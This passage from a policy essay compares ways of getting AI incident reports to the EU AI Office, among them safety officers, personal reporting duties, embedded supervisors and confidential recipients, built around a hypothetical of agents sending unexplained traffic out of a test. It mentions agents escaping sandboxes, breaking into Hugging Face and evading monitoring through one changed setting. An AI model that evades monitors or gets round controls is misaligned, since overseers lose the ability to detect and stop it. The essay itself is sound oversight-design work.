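Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that would make such questions quicker to answer. It would give each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. The monitoring team could then phone the owner and ask why the agents might be contacting those addresses. Three of the researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping more records, but the register would be cheap and would probably let the team settle many false alarms within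 minutes.

The officer would still depend on what the monitoring software records. During its review at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made agents' traffic look like another kind of traffic, so the software skipped it. If the monitoring in Toronto had a flaw like that, there would be no alert on Monday, just as Roche's unread reports never reached its safety database.

An internal audit team could check whether a company's logs, access controls and alerts work in its live systems as well as in controlled tests. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes such a team. Its head would be an employee who reports directly to the board, but outside specialists could do some of the work.

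Keeping up with model releases is a problem for auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release about three between yearly audits. More frequent audits would help but take more of the safety staff's time.

A company might also choose not to look very hard for incidents. LawAI therefore wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting them, along with wider reporting duties.

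The main weakness of this design is that information about an incident may never leave the company. Charnock and colleagues warn that the designated employee may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, or too little influence with the board to get it addressed. Even if the officer in Toronto handled Monday's alert perfectly, the AI Office would still not know that the agents had reached the internet.

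### A personal duty to report

The developer would name one person, probably the safety officer, who would have a personal duty to tell the AI Office if they suspect that AI agents have got around a control. The duty would be modelled on the British law on money laundering reporting officers, who can go to prison for failing to report a suspicion.

Sharma (2025) argues that the main problem with AI is that engineers either do not know how to build better systems or are told not to. A reporting duty would do little to improve engineers' skills, but an officer ordered not to report could reply that keeping quiet would be a crime.

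The duty to report could follow LawAI's proposed changes to California's SB 53, which would require developers to report whenever a model circumvented their controls, even if nobody was harmed. LawAI prefers observable triggers because a developer can rarely be confident that an incident has "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe, which is SB 53's current test for reporting deception. LawAI would place the duty on the company, so making an individual liable too would go beyond its proposal.

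The monitoring team must therefore tell the officer on Monday. Unless someone finds an innocent cause within 72 hours, New York's deadline for companies, the officer must tell the AI Office by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The officer can report in a few lines which test it was, when the traffic started, where the data went, and that the company does not know why.

One objection is that the officer would become a scapegoat. A chief executive who had refused to pay for better logging could keep their job while the officer faced prosecution. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the effect of excessive personal exposure to a surgeon keeping a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The best safety engineers might likewise refuse this post. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a person by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than by the outcome. The law could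 follow this approach by punishing only concealment. It could also hold responsible any managers who rejected the officer's written request for staff or access.

Over-reporting is another danger. As Takáts's model predicts, an officer who fears prison for a missed report more than the waste of an unnecessary one will report almost everything. Letting the officer close alerts that turn out to be harmless, without reporting them, would reduce the number of reports, but it would also tempt the officer to accept the first harmless explanation. Internal auditors could check for this by reopening a random sample of closed alerts.

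Self-incrimination is a bigger problem for a reporting officer at an AI developer than for one at a bank. Bank officers mostly report customers, but this officer would be reporting their employer, and perhaps their own mistake. In the United States, individuals but not companies can refuse to give incriminating evidence. A law could bar prosecutors from using the report against the person who sent it but still let them use the underlying logs. The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing gives much weaker protection.

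The threat of prison can make officers report the problems they know about, but it cannot make them recognise a problem. Even an honest officer has nothing to report if the engineers blame a software update and the officer believes them. On-call staff at OpenAI similarly advised in June that there was no need to stop the test.

### Supervisors inside the company

An independent supervisor might recognise a serious danger sooner. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) proposes a law that would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. Government officials could then read internal documents, observe meetings and question staff. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

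Charnock and colleagues list *Supervising Risk* by Werbach and Conti-Brown (2026) among several works arguing that AI could learn from industries that use on-site reviews. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, thinks AI supervisors would not usually need to live on site, because it matters more that the same people watch the same company all the time.

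The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this does not make the evaluators supervisors. A bank supervisor's pay is outside the bank's control, and the supervisor can move through known steps from a question to a warning to an order, then freeze a product if the bank still does nothing. An evaluator with a desk at the developer and a right to publish lacks that protected pay, those steps and the power to freeze a product.

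They would pay AI supervisors from a fund to which all the developers contributed. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated size
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a *sandbox*, meaning a sealed test environment

The Toronto agents may already be outside their test environment. A supervisor who reads the same alerts as the monitoring team sees the traffic on Monday and remembers a similar alert from another test the week before. The supervisor tells the safety officer that day, the board on Tuesday if the test is still running, and the government on Wednesday. The supervisor can order the test stopped at any point.

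Those limits are short because an incident can escalate within days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about three days after they got back onto the internet. By then, a procedure that allowed three working days for each step would still have been on its first step.

Charnock and colleagues would reserve reports to government for particularly serious or unresolved concerns, such as imminent threats to safety, so unexplained traffic might not qualify. They also expect that, as long as hosting evaluators is voluntary, some developers will refuse evaluators who can report them. METR's public account of its first review at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for escalating a concern. Anthropic fixed one serious bug within a day, but if it had refused, METR would have had nobody in particular to turn to.

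Rosenbacke and colleagues think a contract could get supervision started. New York's banks, for example, examined one another through their clearing house before the United States had a central bank. But Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could withdraw from a contract just when having to stop would cost it most, so lasting supervision needs a law.

Supervisors would see more of a developer's trade secrets than any other outsider. Developers could keep them away from unrelated work, log what they read, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Wills adds that hackers would want whatever information the supervisors held, which is a good reason to keep most of it on the developer's premises.

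Capture is harder to prevent. Wills thinks the risk is greatest where companies can pay much more than the government, as AI developers can. Supervisors also depend on information the company selects, even when their teams are large. Before the London Whale losses, JPMorgan's supervisors did not notice when reports stopped arriving.

Supervision does not guarantee action either. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, notes that the three large American banks that failed in spring 2023 were the second, third and fourth largest failures in the country's history. Supervisors had been watching all three. Switzerland's regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before it collapsed in March 2023.

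The opposite mistake is also possible. If the traffic in Toronto did come from a software update, a long stop would waste expensive research time. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's longer article, acknowledges that supervisors can have real power with little oversight of their own. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore keep emergency stops short unless an independent body extended them, and give the developer a fast appeal.

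### A confidential recipient that cannot punish

In American aviation, the agency that learns from pilots' mistakes is separate from the one that punishes them. Pilots can report a mistake to NASA, which removes their names from the report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

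LawAI suggests a similar *safe harbour*, or protection from sanctions, for AI developers that report incidents. As a milder alternative, the AI Office could announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. This would be easier to introduce, but a cautious company lawyer would trust it less, because the same office would receive the reports and decide whom to fine.

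A separate recipient could also compare reports from different companies. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a UN scientific panel has said that any one company or country will see too few incidents to spot some patterns. If two other developers had reported odd traffic through the same software, the recipient could warn Toronto within days. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not let California share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure.

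Companies may write less down if they worry that a court will make them hand over their incident reports. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A law could ease this worry by keeping incident reports confidential and out of lawsuits, while leaving the original logs available to the courts.

In the example, anyone on the monitoring team can report the traffic, and they keep the protection if they do so within ten days. But reporting is voluntary, and the recipient cannot stop the test. Removing names would also hide less than in aviation. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of the test might identify the company.

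Safe harbours can also let companies escape penalties just by filing a report. The protection should therefore cover the report and honest mistakes, and leave the AI Office free to act on other evidence of deliberate concealment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that earlier proposals have different and sometimes conflicting goals. It is hard for one office both to learn from incidents and to enforce the rules, because learning requires people to be candid and enforcement requires evidence against them.

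### How the designs compare

| Design | Who learns of the traffic | Who must tell whom, and by when | What could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | The Vienna firm, on Friday | The firm tells the AI Office by the following Wednesday | The firm accepts the developer's explanation |
| Safety officer | The officer, within an hour | The monitoring team tells the officer, who tells the board if the concern is serious or unresolved | Nobody outside the company hears |
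| Personal duty | The officer, on Monday | The officer tells the AI Office by Thursday unless there is an innocent cause | The officer honestly suspects nothing, or reports everything |
| Supervisors | A supervisor, on Monday | The supervisor tells the officer on Monday, the board on Tuesday and the government on Wednesday | Capture, selected information or too few staff |
| Confidential recipient | The recipient, if someone reports | Nobody has to, but protection ends after ten days | Nobody reports, and the recipient cannot stop the test |

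All of these designs need somebody to record the traffic. The Next Web points out that none of the monitoring in place caught OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Developers should therefore start with the safety officer who controls monitoring, combined with a duty on the company to report when its agents seem to have got around a control and nobody can explain within a few days how they did it. That combination would have brought the Toronto traffic to the AI Office's attention on Thursday, and it needs no new agency.

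A personal penalty for concealment would strengthen the reporting role, and a confidential recipient would help with cases that fall below the threshold. Supervisors would add the most, because they can question the company's explanation and stop the test, but they need the most skilled people. Improving the representative's role would probably achieve least at the largest developers, since OpenAI and Google say they do not need a representative or do not name one.

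### How much the AI Office could handle

In July 2026, 36 of the AI Office's 145 staff worked in its evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Bank supervision needs far more people per company. Bennett reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups, or 120 to 160 in total, about as many as the whole AI Office employs. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, and teams of the same size for them would need 45 to 120 people. If all 38 posts that the Commission has requested went to the evaluation unit, it would have 74 people, enough for three or four such teams with no one left for other work.

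Regulators could cover the cost by charging AI developers, as regulators in industries such as finance usually charge the companies they supervise. Hiring may still be an obstacle. Wills concedes that governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries, but hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract some people anyway.

A reporting duty needs fewer staff than supervision, but the reports could still overwhelm those staff. If ten developers each sent the AI Office five unexplained alerts a week, it would receive 2,600 a year, or about 72 for each member of the evaluation unit, who also has models to test. Most of the alerts would turn out to be caused by software updates and similar faults.

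The Office could keep this manageable by asking for only a few lines at first and letting developers withdraw a notice once they had found the cause. Its staff would investigate an alert if it stayed unexplained for more than a week, or sooner if several companies reported the same thing. They would also need to check some withdrawn notices, because a developer in a hurry to restart a test has an incentive to accept "probably misconfiguration" as the cause.
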